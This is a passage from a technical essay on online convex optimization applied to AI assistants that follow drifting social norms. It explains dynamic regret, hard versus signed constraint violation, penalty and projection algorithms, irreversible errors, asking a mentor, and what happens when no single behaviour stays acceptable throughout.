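*Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026), a paper on keeping network data fresh, uses the same bound with the step size for a fixed target. The paper calls the term G√T·P_T in its regret bound unavoidable, but this is true only with that step size. Zhang and colleagues have a method whose regret grows with the square root of P_T instead.

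### A lower bound, and several step sizes at once

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the order of this upper bound. For any algorithm and any path length τ up to TD, an adversary can choose losses and a comparator of path length at most τ that cause regret of order G√(T(D² + Dτ)). With D and G fixed, this matches the upper bound's order of √(T(1 + P_T)).

The proof divides the T rounds into about τ/D blocks. Within each block the comparator stays still, and the adversary chooses losses that make a fixed comparator as hard as possible to match. For example, it can toss a coin in each round to decide whether the loss slopes up or down. The system cannot predict the tosses, but over the L rounds of a block one direction will typically come up about √L more times than the other, and the comparator can exploit that lead in hindsight. Between blocks the comparator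 may jump across the whole set, adding D to the path length. Summed over the blocks, the regret is at least (G/2)√(TDτ), or about 173 for the figures above, roughly a third of the upper bound of 500.

The best step size depends on P_T, which nobody knows in advance. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by running several copies of gradient descent side by side, each with twice the step size of the one before. Their method, Ader, works as follows in each round:

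1. Every copy proposes an action.
2. The system takes a weighted average of the proposals.
3. Once the loss is known, the system multiplies each copy's weight by e^(−α × that copy's loss), where α is a fixed constant, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

For 10,000 rounds, the method needs only eight copies, with step sizes from about 0.019 to 2.4, and for a million rounds it needs eleven. For any path length, one copy has a step size within a factor of two of the best one, and the weighting adds little to that copy's regret. In the example with P_T = 12, the regret bound is about 900, compared with 500 for a developer who knew P_T and 1,300 for the step size that ignores movement.

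Scoring eight proposals per round would require a lot of feedback. In an improved version, Zhang and colleagues replace the loss with its tangent at the action taken, so one gradient is enough to update every copy. For an assistant, people would only have to judge the reply it gave. The algorithms in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2025) also don't need the path length in advance, in problems with separate constraints.

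### Movement that the system can predict

Path length counts a regular cycle as constant change. In the office chat that is looser on Fridays, suppose the expected level is 0.5 from Monday to Thursday and 0.7 on Friday, with one round per working day. The level moves a total of 0.4 a week, or 0.08 per round. Over many rounds, the bound against a comparator that follows this cycle approaches √(2 × 0.08) = 0.4 per round. An assistant that stayed at 0.5 would lose only 0.04 per round on average.

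A universal guarantee limits the damage, because it also applies to the comparator that stays at 0.5. Zhang and colleagues offer a better solution for changes that follow a known pattern. They give the system a model Φ_t of how the target moves, apply it after every gradient step, and count only the comparator's departures from it, Σ ‖u_{t+1} − Φ_t(u_t)‖. If the model adds 0.2 before each Friday and subtracts it afterwards, the cycle adds nothing to this sum. Someone still has to notice the cycle and describe it correctly, and the model must not push any two points further apart, which a simple shift never does.

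### Restarting

A system can also adapt by periodically forgetting everything. Besbes and colleagues take any algorithm with low static regret and restart it every Δ rounds. They prove that its dynamic regret is at most

(T/Δ) × (static regret over Δ rounds) + 2Δ·V_T,

with T/Δ rounded up. The first term covers learning from scratch in every batch. The second arises because the best action may change within a batch. If the losses change by some amount during a batch, an action that was best at one moment is worse than the best at another by at most twice that amount, and the difference may persist for Δ rounds.

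For gradient descent, static regret grows like √Δ, so the two terms balance when Δ is about (T/V_T)^(2/3), and the regret is of order V_T^(1/3)·T^(2/3). With T = 10,000 and V_T = 10, the system restarts every 100 rounds, and for D = G = 1 the bound is 1,000 + 2,000 = 3,000. For the loss |x − c_t|, where the path length is also 10, gradient descent with the best step size has a much lower bound of about 460. The restart bound is looser because it also covers cases where path length gives no useful bound, such as the two greetings that keep swapping places.

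Besbes and colleagues show that no method can improve on this order when the system sees only noisy gradients. Jadbabaie and colleagues note that with exact feedback, a system can repeat the best action from the previous round, and its regret is then at most of order V_T. An assistant that saw each c_t exactly and copied it in the next round would lose |c_t − c_{t−1}| in round t. With P_T = 12, these losses add up to about 12, compared with the gradient-descent bound of 500. Most of that bound is there to allow for misleading feedback.

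Restarts have practical drawbacks. Sarkar and Sinha criticise methods that start from scratch whenever an estimate proves too low, because they throw away data that could still be useful. A developer must also guess V_T to choose Δ. If the developer picks Δ for a constant total change, and the actual total grows like T^(1/4), the guarantee weakens from order T^(3/4) to order T^(11/12). Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the regret bound rises from 1,000 to about 4,600.

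Besbes and colleagues also prove that gradient descent does as well as restarting when it uses a constant step size proportional to (V_T/T)^(1/3). Steps that shrink like 1/√t work well for a fixed target but can do badly when the target moves. By round 1,000,000 such a step is 0.001, so an assistant would need about 600 rounds to move from 0.2 to 0.8.

### Discounting old data

Discounting gradually reduces the weight of old data. With a discount factor β between 0 and 1, data from s rounds ago has weight β^s. The weights add up to at most 1/(1 − β), so β = 0.99 gives a memory of roughly 100 rounds.

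In the earlier example, users expected 0.2 for 900 rounds and then 0.8. An assistant that used the plain average of all the levels it had seen would be at 0.26 after 100 rounds of the new norm and at 0.35 after 300. With β = 0.99, it would be at 0.58 and 0.77. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (2024) likewise attributes the failure of a standard prediction method to weighing all rounds equally. *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites as its motivation a result that methods relying on the whole past can have dynamic regret proportional to T even when change is mild.

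Theorists usually analyse these methods through discounted regret, Σ β^(t−s)(ℓ_s(x_s) − ℓ_s(u)), summed over all rounds s up to the present round t. *Discounted Adaptive Online Learning* (2024) describes it as incomparable with dynamic regret, since it uses a single fixed comparator. But Xie and colleagues convert guarantees of low discounted regret at every round into a bound on dynamic regret. The comparator's movement contributes at most βG·P_T/(1 − β) to this bound. With β = 0.99 and G = 1, a shift of 0.6 contributes up to about 59, roughly the loss from being 0.6 away from the norm for 100 rounds. A smaller β reduces this contribution but makes the system more sensitive to noise.

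The best β depends on how quickly the norm is moving, which may change. *Discounted Online Convex Optimization* (2025) gives the example of stock prediction, where recent data matter more in volatile periods than in stable ones. A system can avoid choosing β by keeping its static regret low over every run of consecutive rounds, a property called low strongly adaptive regret. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret* (2026) proves that the system's discounted regret is then low too, because discounted regret is a weighted average of the regrets over all the runs that end in the present. Such methods generally run many learners in parallel, which takes more computation than plain discounting, and *Discounted Adaptive Online Learning* notes that the computation per round grows over time.

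### Steady drift and the frequency of feedback

Suppose a norm drifts by v per round without ever slowing. The path length is then about vT, and with the best step size the bound on average excess loss is

G√(D²/T + 2Dv).

The first term under the root comes from the system's starting position and disappears over time. The second term stays, so the average excess settles at no more than about G√(2Dv). Better algorithms cannot remove this problem. Besbes and colleagues prove that if the total change in the loss grows in proportion to T, every method that learns from noisy feedback has worst-case regret proportional to T.

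Surveys measure change per year, so applying the bound requires the number of feedback rounds in a year. The table uses D = G = 1 and a norm that moves 0.02 a year. For comparison, support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls rose by 0.017 a year on a scale from 0 to 1. The acceptability of crying, the fastest-moving everyday norm, rose by about 0.006 a year.

| Feedback rounds per year | Movement per round, v | Bound on long-run average excess, √(2v) | Average excess if the system copied exact reports |
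|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 0.0017 | 0.058 | 0.0017 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.006 | 0.00002 |

Four times as much feedback halves the bound. The figures in the third column are long-run values. With 100 rounds a year and no knowledge of where the norm starts, the bound for the first year is about 0.10, nearly all of it due to the starting position. If the system starts within 0.1 of the norm, the first-year bound falls to about 0.022.

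Losses with more curvature, such as squared distance, allow faster rates. For these, Wang and colleagues list a best possible regret of order T^(1/3)·P_T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Under steady drift, that is v^(2/3) per round, or about 0.003 at 100 rounds a year, before constants. Because this is a squared distance, the figure to compare with 0.02 is its square root, which is nearly 0.06.

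A round requires feedback about the norm, so the number of replies an assistant gives does not appear in these calculations. If an assistant answers a million messages a day and its developer asks a panel about acceptable language once a month, it goes through 12 rounds a year. The daily replies bring it no closer to the norm, and any error affects all of them. A developer who collects judgements only once, before release, provides no further rounds. Ratings of an answer's usefulness do not help either, unless they also reveal whether its language was acceptable.

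Late feedback weakens the guarantee further. *Dynamic Optimistic Constrained OCO with Memory via Delay Equivalence* (Abdullah, Elayoubi and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that try to predict feedback before it arrives. If feedback arrives m rounds late, the paper's bound grows by a factor of (m + 1)^(3/2), which is 8 for a delay of three rounds.

The timing of the rounds matters as well, because the bound applies only to rounds in which people gave feedback. A hundred ratings collected in one afternoon each year have the same path length as a hundred spread over the year, and therefore the same bound. If the norm jumped from 0.2 to 0.8 the day after the ratings, the assistant would be 0.6 away from it for almost a year, and none of its replies in that time would count towards its regret.

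## Constraint violation: measuring how far a system breaks the norms

People usually mind a reply that is too coarse more than one that is too stiff by the same amount, so breaches are worth counting separately from the loss. Researchers add up the constraint values g_t(x_t) in different ways, and only some of them let good behaviour in one round, where the value is negative, make up for a breach in another.

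### Three totals

Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, defines three measures:

- Terminal violation is the sum of all the values, or zero if that sum is negative.
- Budget violation is the largest sum over any run of consecutive rounds, or zero if no run has a positive sum.
- Hard violation is the sum of the positive values only.

If the values alternate between −1 and +1 over an even number of rounds T, terminal violation is 0, budget violation is 1 and hard violation is T/2. After 1,000 rounds the system has broken the norm 500 times, and the first measure shows nothing wrong. In the five-round example with coarse language, the values were −0.1, 0, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. They add up to −0.1, so terminal violation is again zero, while the other two measures are both 0.3. Terminal violation is never larger than budget violation, which is never larger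 than hard violation. (Many papers in this field use "cumulative constraint violation" for hard violation, and others use it for a signed total, so their bounds are not always comparable.)

Terminal violation suits a quota that matters only as a final total, such as a yearly spending limit. It can miss a long run of excess that follows a quiet period. For example, an office might let an assistant send each employee an average of one unprompted reminder a day. If the assistant sends none for 100 days and then three a day for 50 days, terminal violation is zero. Budget violation is 100, because each of the 50 busy days exceeds the limit by two reminders and the earlier quiet days don't offset the excess. Aggarwal interprets budget violation as the size of the reserve that the system needs. The reserve is like a battery that starts full, drains when the system exceeds its limit and recharges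 when the system stays below it, but never beyond its capacity. An employee's patience may work in a similar way. Two reminders every other day would need a reserve of 1, while three a day for 50 days would need 100.

Insults should be measured as hard violation, because courtesy towards one user doesn't make up for insulting another, and a user who has been insulted is unlikely to let polite replies offset the insult. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, objected to signed totals because they allow this kind of offsetting. In a toy experiment, an earlier method designed for signed totals kept swinging across the limit, whereas their own method, which counts only positive values, followed the limit closely.

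Hard violation is the same for ten breaches of size 0.1 as for one breach of size 1. Yuan and Lamperski therefore also sum the squares of the positive values, so the one large breach counts ten times as much as the ten small ones combined. For one smooth constraint that never changes, they prove that no single breach is larger than order T^(−1/6), provided that the first breach is within that bound. Over a million rounds, the bound is 0.1, ignoring constants. No comparable bound can hold for a norm that may drop without warning.

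None of these totals measures a privacy breach well. If an assistant reveals a patient's diagnosis to her employer, later discretion does not undo the disclosure. The damage may be about the same whether the assistant reveals it once or five times, so whether it ever does so matters most. Most of the theory nevertheless concerns hard violation, and the bounds on it have improved quickly.

### A penalty that grows with past breaches

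*Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2024) turns the constrained problem into an ordinary unconstrained one. Its algorithm adds to the loss a penalty for breaking the norm, increases the penalty as breaches accumulate, and runs gradient descent on the sum. The algorithm's settings depend on the total number of rounds T, which a developer rarely knows. Sarkar and Sinha removed this requirement in a version whose bounds hold after every round t.

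As before, G is the steepest possible slope, now of both the loss and the constraint function, and D is the width of the action set. Each round runs as follows:

1. The system takes action x_t and sees ℓ_t and g_t.
2. It replaces negative constraint values with zero, so that good rounds earn no credit, and divides both functions by 2GD. Call the results f_t for the loss and h_t for the breach.
3. It updates a running total of breaches, Q_t = (λ_{t−1}/λ_t)Q_{t−1} + h_t(x_t), starting from zero.
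4. It gives the breach a weight of w_t = λ_t·e^(λ_t Q_t) and forms the penalised loss f_t(x) + w_t h_t(x).
5. It takes a gradient step on the penalised loss and projects the result onto the fixed set of possible actions. The step size is D/√(2S_t), where S_t is the sum of the squared slopes so far.

The numbers λ_t determine how sharply the penalty responds to the running total:

λ_t = 1 / (4√t · √(ln t + 1) · (ln(ln t + 1) + 1)).

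They shrink over time, which would weaken the penalty for old breaches. The factor λ_{t−1}/λ_t in step 3 is at least 1 and exactly compensates for this. It also keeps Q_t from falling below the true scaled total of breaches, so any upper bound on Q_t also bounds hard violation.

### Why the penalty controls both totals

Both bounds follow from one inequality. E_t denotes e^(λ_t Q_t), which starts at 1 and never decreases, and x* is an action that is acceptable in every round.

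1. The exponential function is convex, so e^a − e^b is at most (a − b)e^a. From one round to the next, λ_t Q_t grows by λ_t h_t(x_t). Hence E_t − E_{t−1} ≤ w_t h_t(x_t).

2. Add the scaled excess loss f_t(x_t) − f_t(x*) to both sides. Since x* is acceptable, h_t(x*) = 0, and the right-hand side becomes the difference between the penalised losses of x_t and x*.

3. Sum over all rounds. With R for the scaled regret, this gives E_t − 1 + R ≤ the regret of gradient descent on the penalised losses.

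4. The adaptive step size guarantees that this last regret is at most √2·D·√S_t. The slope of the penalised loss in round s is at most (1 + w_s)/(2D), so the guarantee is no more than √t + √(Σ w_s²).

5. Each weight w_s equals λ_s E_s, and E_s is at most E_t. The λ values shrink fast enough that their squares add up to less than 1/4. So √(Σ w_s²) is at most E_t/2.

Together these steps give

R + E_t/2 ≤ √t + 1.

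Since E_t is at least 1, R is at most √t + 1/2. Undoing the scaling and rounding up gives a regret of at most 2GD(√t + 1).

For the violation bound, use the fact that regret cannot be hugely negative. The scaled loss differs by at most 1/2 between any two actions, so R is at least −t/2. Then E_t is at most t + 2√t + 2, which is below 4t from the second round on. Taking logarithms, λ_t Q_t ≤ ln 4t. Hence hard violation after t rounds is at most

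8GD · √t · √(ln t + 1) · (ln(ln t + 1) + 1) · ln 4t.

This works because the penalty grows exponentially. A system that breaks the norm can reduce its total loss by at most an amount proportional to t, and the penalty reaches that amount while the running total of violations is still small compared with t. The original method of Sinha and Vaze has the same structure, with a violation bound of order √T·log T.

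Sarkar and Sinha give a version for a moving comparator, in which both bounds grow by a factor of √(1 + P_t), where P_t is the path length, or the total distance the best acceptable action moves from round to round.

### What the bound is worth in practice

When G = D = 1 and some action is acceptable, no breach can exceed 1, so hard violation after t rounds is at most t whatever the system does. A useful bound must be lower than t.

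| Rounds t | Printed bound on hard violation | Bound per round | Bound on regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 90,000 | 9.0 | 0.020 |
| 4.1 million | about 4.1 million | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| 1 billion | about 106 million | 0.11 | 0.00006 |

The violation bound first drops below t after about 4.1 million rounds. Until then, it doesn't rule out a system that breaks the norm as badly as possible in every round. For a moving comparator with a path length of 12, the bound takes about 100 million rounds to drop below t.

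A developer who collects feedback 1,000 times a year would need about 4,100 years to reach 4.1 million rounds. A system that sends a million replies a day would need only about four days if each reply fully revealed the norm, but the bound would allow every reply in those four days to be unacceptable.

Bounds are often pessimistic, and in Sarkar and Sinha's simulations of routing data through a network, their method did better than both the original version and one that restarts periodically. But it can still do badly in an easy case. In the coarse-language example, suppose that the limit is always 0 and the assistant starts there. The loss −x pushes the assistant towards coarser language with a scaled slope of 1/2, and the penalty pushes back with a slope of w_t/2, so the assistant doesn't move back towards the limit until w_t exceeds 1. With the published settings, it reaches the coarsest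 possible language in the third round and stays there until about round 190,000, even though it can see throughout that the limit is 0.

A developer would have to choose more aggressive settings, because these were chosen to make a proof work for every possible sequence. But the delay comes from the design of the penalty method, which uses the revealed limit only to change the next loss slightly. The projection in the five-round example used the limit directly and corrected the breach one round later.

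### Projecting onto every limit seen so far

In *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation*, Vaze and Sinha (2025) take a gradient step on the latest loss after each round, then project the result onto the set of actions that satisfy every constraint revealed so far. The method's regret is of order √T, and its constraint violation depends on the shapes of the sets.

In one dimension the violation bound is a constant, as the coarse-language example shows. The assistant never goes above the lowest limit it has seen, so a new breach can occur only when the limit falls to a new low, and the breach is no larger than the drop from the old low. These drops add up to at most 1, so hard violation never exceeds 1, regardless of the number of rounds. Vaze and Sinha gave an explicit example of the same kind of problem in which the penalty method's violation grows like √T·log T.

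The method that achieves this low violation can't follow norms that loosen, because the set of actions that satisfy every past constraint can only shrink. In the five-round example, the assistant would have stayed at 0.3 after the limit rose again to 0.5. Crying and same-sex marriage both became more acceptable over twenty years, and a system using this method would not have adjusted to either change. Static regret does not reveal this problem, because its comparator must also satisfy the strictest limit. If the limits conflict, no action satisfies all of them, and the method has nothing to project onto.

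Most norms also involve more than one number. For example, an assistant may choose both how coarse and how familiar to be, and people may tolerate either one but not both. With two dimensions, the adversary can cut off corners of the allowed set from many directions, so the argument from the lowest limit no longer works. Researchers widely believed that, in this case, any method with regret of order √T could not avoid violation of order √T.

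*Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) disproved this by showing that in two dimensions the projection method's violation is at most 4GD·T^(1/3) after T rounds. With G = D = 1, this bound is lower than T from the ninth round on, and after 10,000 rounds it is about 86, compared with about 90,000 for the penalty method's bound.

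The proof tracks the area and perimeter of the allowed set. Suppose a new constraint cuts off the point where the system is, so the system has to move a distance p to get back inside. The cut has a width w, measured along the new edge across the old set.

- If w is small compared with p, the constraint has removed a narrow spike, and the perimeter shrinks by at least a fixed fraction of p. Since the perimeter is finite, all such moves together add up to no more than a constant.
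- If w is large, the area shrinks by at least pw/2 and the perimeter by roughly p²/w or more. The width cancels when these are multiplied, so the product is at least of order p³.

The set starts with limited area and perimeter. If there are T breaches of equal size p, each can use up about 1/T of both, so p³ is at most of order 1/T² and p is at most of order T^(−2/3). The total violation over T rounds is therefore at most of order T^(1/3).

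### How much further violation can fall

In *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm*, Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (July 2026) constructed a sequence of losses and constraints on which the projection method's violation is at least of order T^((d−1)/(2d)) in d dimensions. This bound is T^(1/4) in two dimensions and approaches √T as d increases. It contradicts an earlier conjecture by Balasundaram and colleagues that the violation is constant in two dimensions, as it is in one, and that a finer analysis would prove it.

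In two dimensions, the adversary works inwards through about √T concentric circles and marks about T^(1/4) points on each. When the system reaches a marked point, the adversary adds a constraint that excludes it, causing a violation of order 1/√T. The losses then move the system to the next marked point, where this repeats. The total violation is about √T × T^(1/4) × 1/√T = T^(1/4).

No society plans its norms this way, but the pattern is partly realistic. A company often writes a new rule in response to something an assistant has just done, so constraints tend to tighten right around the system's current behavior. The sequence is unrealistic because it contains so many precisely aimed changes, each removing only a sliver of the allowed behavior.

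The true rate for the projection method in two dimensions lies between T^(1/4) and T^(1/3), or between about 32 and 100 after a million rounds, ignoring constants. Other methods might do better. The best general lower bound that Balasundaram and colleagues cite for methods with √T regret is a violation of order √d, which does not grow with T.

In higher dimensions, Sarkar and Sinha proved in a separate 2026 paper that the projection method's violation is at most of order √T, without the logarithm. Their proof bounds the length of the path that the projections trace out, and the bound's constant can grow with the dimension d like d^(d/2), which is 100,000 for ten dimensions. Sarkar and Chakrabartty (2026), in *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets*, reduced this factor to order √(d·log(1 + d)), which is about 5 for ten dimensions.

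The method maintains a point z_t that satisfies every constraint up to round t, and plays z_{t−1} in round t because the newest constraint is not yet known. The violation in that round is then at most G times the distance from z_{t−1} to z_t. To keep this distance small, the method uses a known procedure for staying inside a shrinking set with little movement. That procedure doesn't account for losses, so the method also tests each proposed point, and if the accumulated loss would be too high, it jumps to the best point in the current set and starts again. For losses that curve upwards at least as steeply as a parabola, regret and violation both fall to order log T.

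| Method | Regret | Hard violation | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, Sinha and Vaze | √T | √T·log T | Any dimension |
| Projection, Vaze and Sinha | √T | Constant | One dimension |
| Projection, Balasundaram and colleagues | √T | At most T^(1/3), at least T^(1/4) on the worst sequence | Two dimensions |
| Small movements, Sarkar and Chakrabartty | √T | √T | Any dimension |
| Small movements, Sarkar and Chakrabartty | log T | log T | Any dimension, strongly curved losses |

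A developer who cares more about breaches than about losses can also accept more regret in exchange for less violation. Sinha and Vaze (2025), in *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, recommend this for safety-critical uses. For a chosen β between 1/2 and 1, their method has regret of about T^β and violation of about T^(1−β) over T rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, setting β = 3/4 over 10,000 rounds gives regret of 1,000 and violation of 10, compared with 100 for each at β = 1/2. However, the computation per round can grow like T^d, so the method is practical only for very small problems.

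All of these rates assume that the system sees the true constraint after each round. Noisy reports make hard violation much harder to control.

### When "acceptable on average" is not enough

Theorists use averages to judge the comparator as well as the system. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, study constraints drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The comparator has to be acceptable only on average over that distribution, and violation is measured as a signed total, so good rounds can cancel breaches. When an adversary chooses the constraints instead, they require the comparator to be acceptable in every round and bound hard violation. They need the stricter requirement because, as Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009, no algorithm can keep both regret and violation sublinear if the comparator only has to satisfy the adversary's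 constraints in total.

For coarse language, a small average violation may be acceptable, since few users would abandon an assistant whose language is 0.01 too coarse. But when a single breach causes permanent harm, even a sublinear bound on hard violation gives little assurance, because it still allows individual breaches.

Suppose an assistant with access to medical records has a chance of 1/(100 + t) of revealing someone's diagnosis in round t. The risk starts at about 1% and falls steadily. Over 10,000 rounds it averages less than 0.05%, and the average tends to zero as the rounds continue. Yet the chance of getting through all T rounds without a disclosure is

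(100/101) × (101/102) × … × ((99 + T)/(100 + T)) = 100/(100 + T),

which is about 1% for T = 10,000. The assistant is learning, in the sense that it gets safer every day, and it is still almost certain to reveal a diagnosis.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the usual goal of sublinear regret assumes that no mistake is irreparable. Most online learning methods in effect try every kind of behaviour and keep what works, which is dangerous when the system is a surgical robot or an assistant with access to medical records. The paper uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors and discriminatory prison sentences.

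A safety margin helps if norms move slowly. If the limit never falls by more than δ between rounds and the system sees the current limit c_t exactly, playing c_t − δ in the next round avoids every breach. Aggarwal cites 2025 work by Hamoud and colleagues that achieves zero violation for slowly changing constraints, provided that some action satisfies them all by some positive amount. But the fall from 0.6 to 0.3 in the five-round example would have required a margin of 0.3, half the original limit. Conventions that change abruptly, like the names in the laboratory experiment, could require a margin so wide that the system would be of little use.

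### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues propose that a system should ask for help before it acts in unfamiliar situations. In their model, the system receives a description of its current situation and either picks an action or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The system's score is the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. Its regret is the mentor's score minus its own.

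The requirement is much stricter than sublinear regret, because the total regret, not just the average per round, must tend to zero as T grows. The number of questions must also grow more slowly than T, so that the system needs less and less supervision. The system learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes the probabilities, since in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe has happened.

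The paper's first result is that, in general, any algorithm whose number of questions to the mentor grows sublinearly with time does arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even if the mentor herself would be certain to avoid catastrophe. In that case, a system that doesn't keep asking at a constant rate is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

Their second result is that both goals are achievable if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn. The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

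- Answers carry over between similar situations. If two situations are a distance r apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other raises the risk by at most L·r, for some constant L. The system does not need to know L.
- The system knows a class of decision rules that contains the mentor's. The class must be learnable in the ordinary sense, where mistakes are recoverable.
- The mentor is available whenever the system asks, and the system acts only after she has answered.
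- The mentor's decision rule never changes.

Suppose a mentor releases information only if its sensitivity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below some threshold. Even this simple class of rules is not learnable if an adversary picks every request exactly, because each new request can fall in the range where the system is still unsure. The class becomes learnable if the requests are random enough that they can't concentrate at one point. Real requests probably are, unless someone is deliberately probing the assistant for weaknesses.

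Similarity may be the weakest assumption for social norms. The same joke, told to the same guests, can be fine at a retirement party and deeply offensive at a funeral. Plaut and colleagues require only that some way of describing situations places similar ones close together, and the system need not be given that description. But if the system's own description leaves out what makes the two occasions different, it cannot tell them apart and will not detect that it needs to ask.

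The guarantee also compares the system only with its mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a system that matches her has zero regret.

For drifting norms, the fixed decision rule is the most serious restriction. The model lets the risks vary between rounds, but only if the mentor's old answers remain nearly as good as her new ones. Suppose instead that people become stricter about health information and the mentor lowers her threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. A system that learned the old threshold years ago has stopped asking about requests at 0.4. Not having to ask makes it self-sufficient, but it also keeps the system from discovering the change, so it will continue to release that information.

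A developer could include the date in the description of each situation, so that the system treats old answers as answers about distant cases. The mentor's rule would then have to cover all future changes in her judgement and still belong to a learnable class, which rules out arbitrary drift. Alternatively, the system could keep asking the mentor at a steady rate. If the threshold moves by at most 0.02 a year and an error of 0.01 is tolerable, asking twice a year about each kind of request would suffice. A sudden jump in the threshold between two questions could still lead to an irreversible disclosure.

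## When no single behaviour stays acceptable throughout

The static bounds on regret and violation depend on common feasibility, the assumption that some single action is acceptable in every round. Balasundaram and colleagues write that all earlier work on their version of the problem makes this assumption. Aggarwal and Sarkar and Sinha do not require the action to be acceptable by any margin, but they still require it to exist.

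A norm with only an upper limit easily meets the assumption that some single behaviour stays acceptable throughout, because a cautious enough system never exceeds the limit. Liu and colleagues give the example of a network controller that can always allocate nothing, and the equivalent for an assistant is to stay silent.

Staying silent is no longer safe when people also object to an AI system doing too little. Suppose an assistant reads a user's email and can interrupt her to warn about a likely scam. Let x be how readily it interrupts, from 0 (never) to 1 (at the slightest suspicion). For 5,000 rounds people find interruptions intrusive, and the norm is x ≤ 0.4. Then a wave of fraud changes their minds, and for the next 5,000 rounds the norm is x ≥ 0.6. The constraint functions, x − 0.4 and 0.6 − x, are both convex, and every round has many acceptable actions, but no value of x is acceptable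 in both halves.

Static regret has no comparator when no single behaviour is acceptable in every round. By the usual convention, the minimum over an empty set is infinite, so every system has a regret of minus infinity and meets any regret bound, however badly it behaves. The violation bound for the penalty method also fails, because its proof needs an action that breaches no norm in any round.

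How much harm the conflict does depends on how often the norm changes. After a single switch, a system can move to the new range and stay there. If a coin toss decides in each round which of the two norms applies, any system's expected total violation grows by at least 0.1 per round. At x = 0.5 the system breaches either norm by 0.1, at x = 0.4 it breaches by 0.2 half the time, and no other action has a lower average.

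### Comparators that comply only on average

Yu and colleagues call the comparator that must be acceptable in every round "rather restrictive". But Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (2009) that, in general, no system can match a comparator that only has to comply on average.

Their result concerns a repeated game in which a player and an opponent choose at the same time. The player wants a high average reward and must keep her average penalty at or below a limit in the long run. The comparator is the best fixed mix of actions, chosen with hindsight, that would have met the penalty limit on average against the opponent's actual choices. Mannor and colleagues give a game with two actions on each side and a limit of zero. With labels for an office assistant, it looks like this:

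| | Relaxed round | Strict round |
|---|---|---|
| Casual reply | Reward 1, penalty −1 | Reward 1, penalty +1 |
| Formal reply | Reward 0, penalty −1 | Reward −1, penalty −1 |

The opponent defeats every strategy as follows:

1. It keeps the rounds strict until casual replies make up no more than three quarters of all replies since the start.
2. It then makes the same number of rounds relaxed, and returns to step 1.

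Step 1 always ends, because an assistant facing strict rounds forever would have to cut its casual replies to half of all its replies to meet the limit. Half of all rounds have been strict by the end of each cycle, so a comparator that was always casual would have an average penalty of 0 and an average reward of 1. At least a quarter of the assistant's replies were formal when step 1 ended, and the relaxed rounds at most double the total. At least an eighth of its replies are still formal at the end of the cycle, so its average reward is at most 7/8. If a cycle ends after 10,000 rounds, the assistant's total reward is at least 1,250 less than the comparator's.

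Common feasibility holds in this game, since formal replies are always acceptable. The impossibility arises because the comparator is chosen with the numbers of relaxed and strict rounds already known, so it can use its slack in relaxed rounds to offset breaches in strict ones. The assistant has to decide before those numbers are known. Mannor and colleagues show that a player can match the comparator when the opponent's choices don't affect the penalties, which means the norm is fixed.

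They also show that when the norm changes, the assistant in this game can secure a long-run average reward of 1 − q, where q is the share of strict rounds. No strategy can guarantee a reward target that is continuous in q and exceeds 1 − q at any value of q. With half the rounds strict, the assistant can secure 0.5, compared with 1 for the comparator that complies on average. A comparator that had to comply in expectation in every round could be casual at most half the time and would get only 0.25. Requiring the comparator to comply in every round therefore makes a guarantee possible, but sets a lower standard than a good system can reach.

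Mannor and colleagues point out that their game is not a case of online convex optimization. *Risk-Aware Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Sun, Dey and Kapoor, 2016) extended their result to that setting. Even with convex losses and constraints, a system that meets the constraints on average can have regret that grows at least in proportion to T against the best action that also meets them on average. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) proposed a compromise in which the comparator must stay within its budget over every window of K rounds. With K = 1 the comparator must comply in every round, and with K = T it must comply only on average.

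For the scam warnings, no fixed action complies even on average. With 5,000 rounds under each norm, the constraint values of any fixed x average ½(x − 0.4) + ½(0.6 − x) = 0.1, and compliance requires an average of zero or less.

### Why a system should not remember every limit

The methods of Sarkar and Chakrabartty and of Balasundaram and colleagues are the most vulnerable to such conflicts. Because they keep every past limit, their allowed set can only shrink. For the scam warnings, this set is the interval from 0 to 0.4 until round 5,000, and the next constraint leaves it empty.

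Gradual drift leads to the same result more slowly. Suppose people accept values of x between 0.3 and 0.6, and both limits rise by 0.02 a year. After ten years they accept 0.5 to 0.8, but only values from 0.5 to 0.6 satisfy every limit so far. A system that enforces all of these limits has raised its lower limit but kept the original upper one. After fifteen years only 0.6 is left, and a year later no value is. Common feasibility lasts until the range has moved by its own width, so a narrow norm can lose it even when opinion moves slowly.

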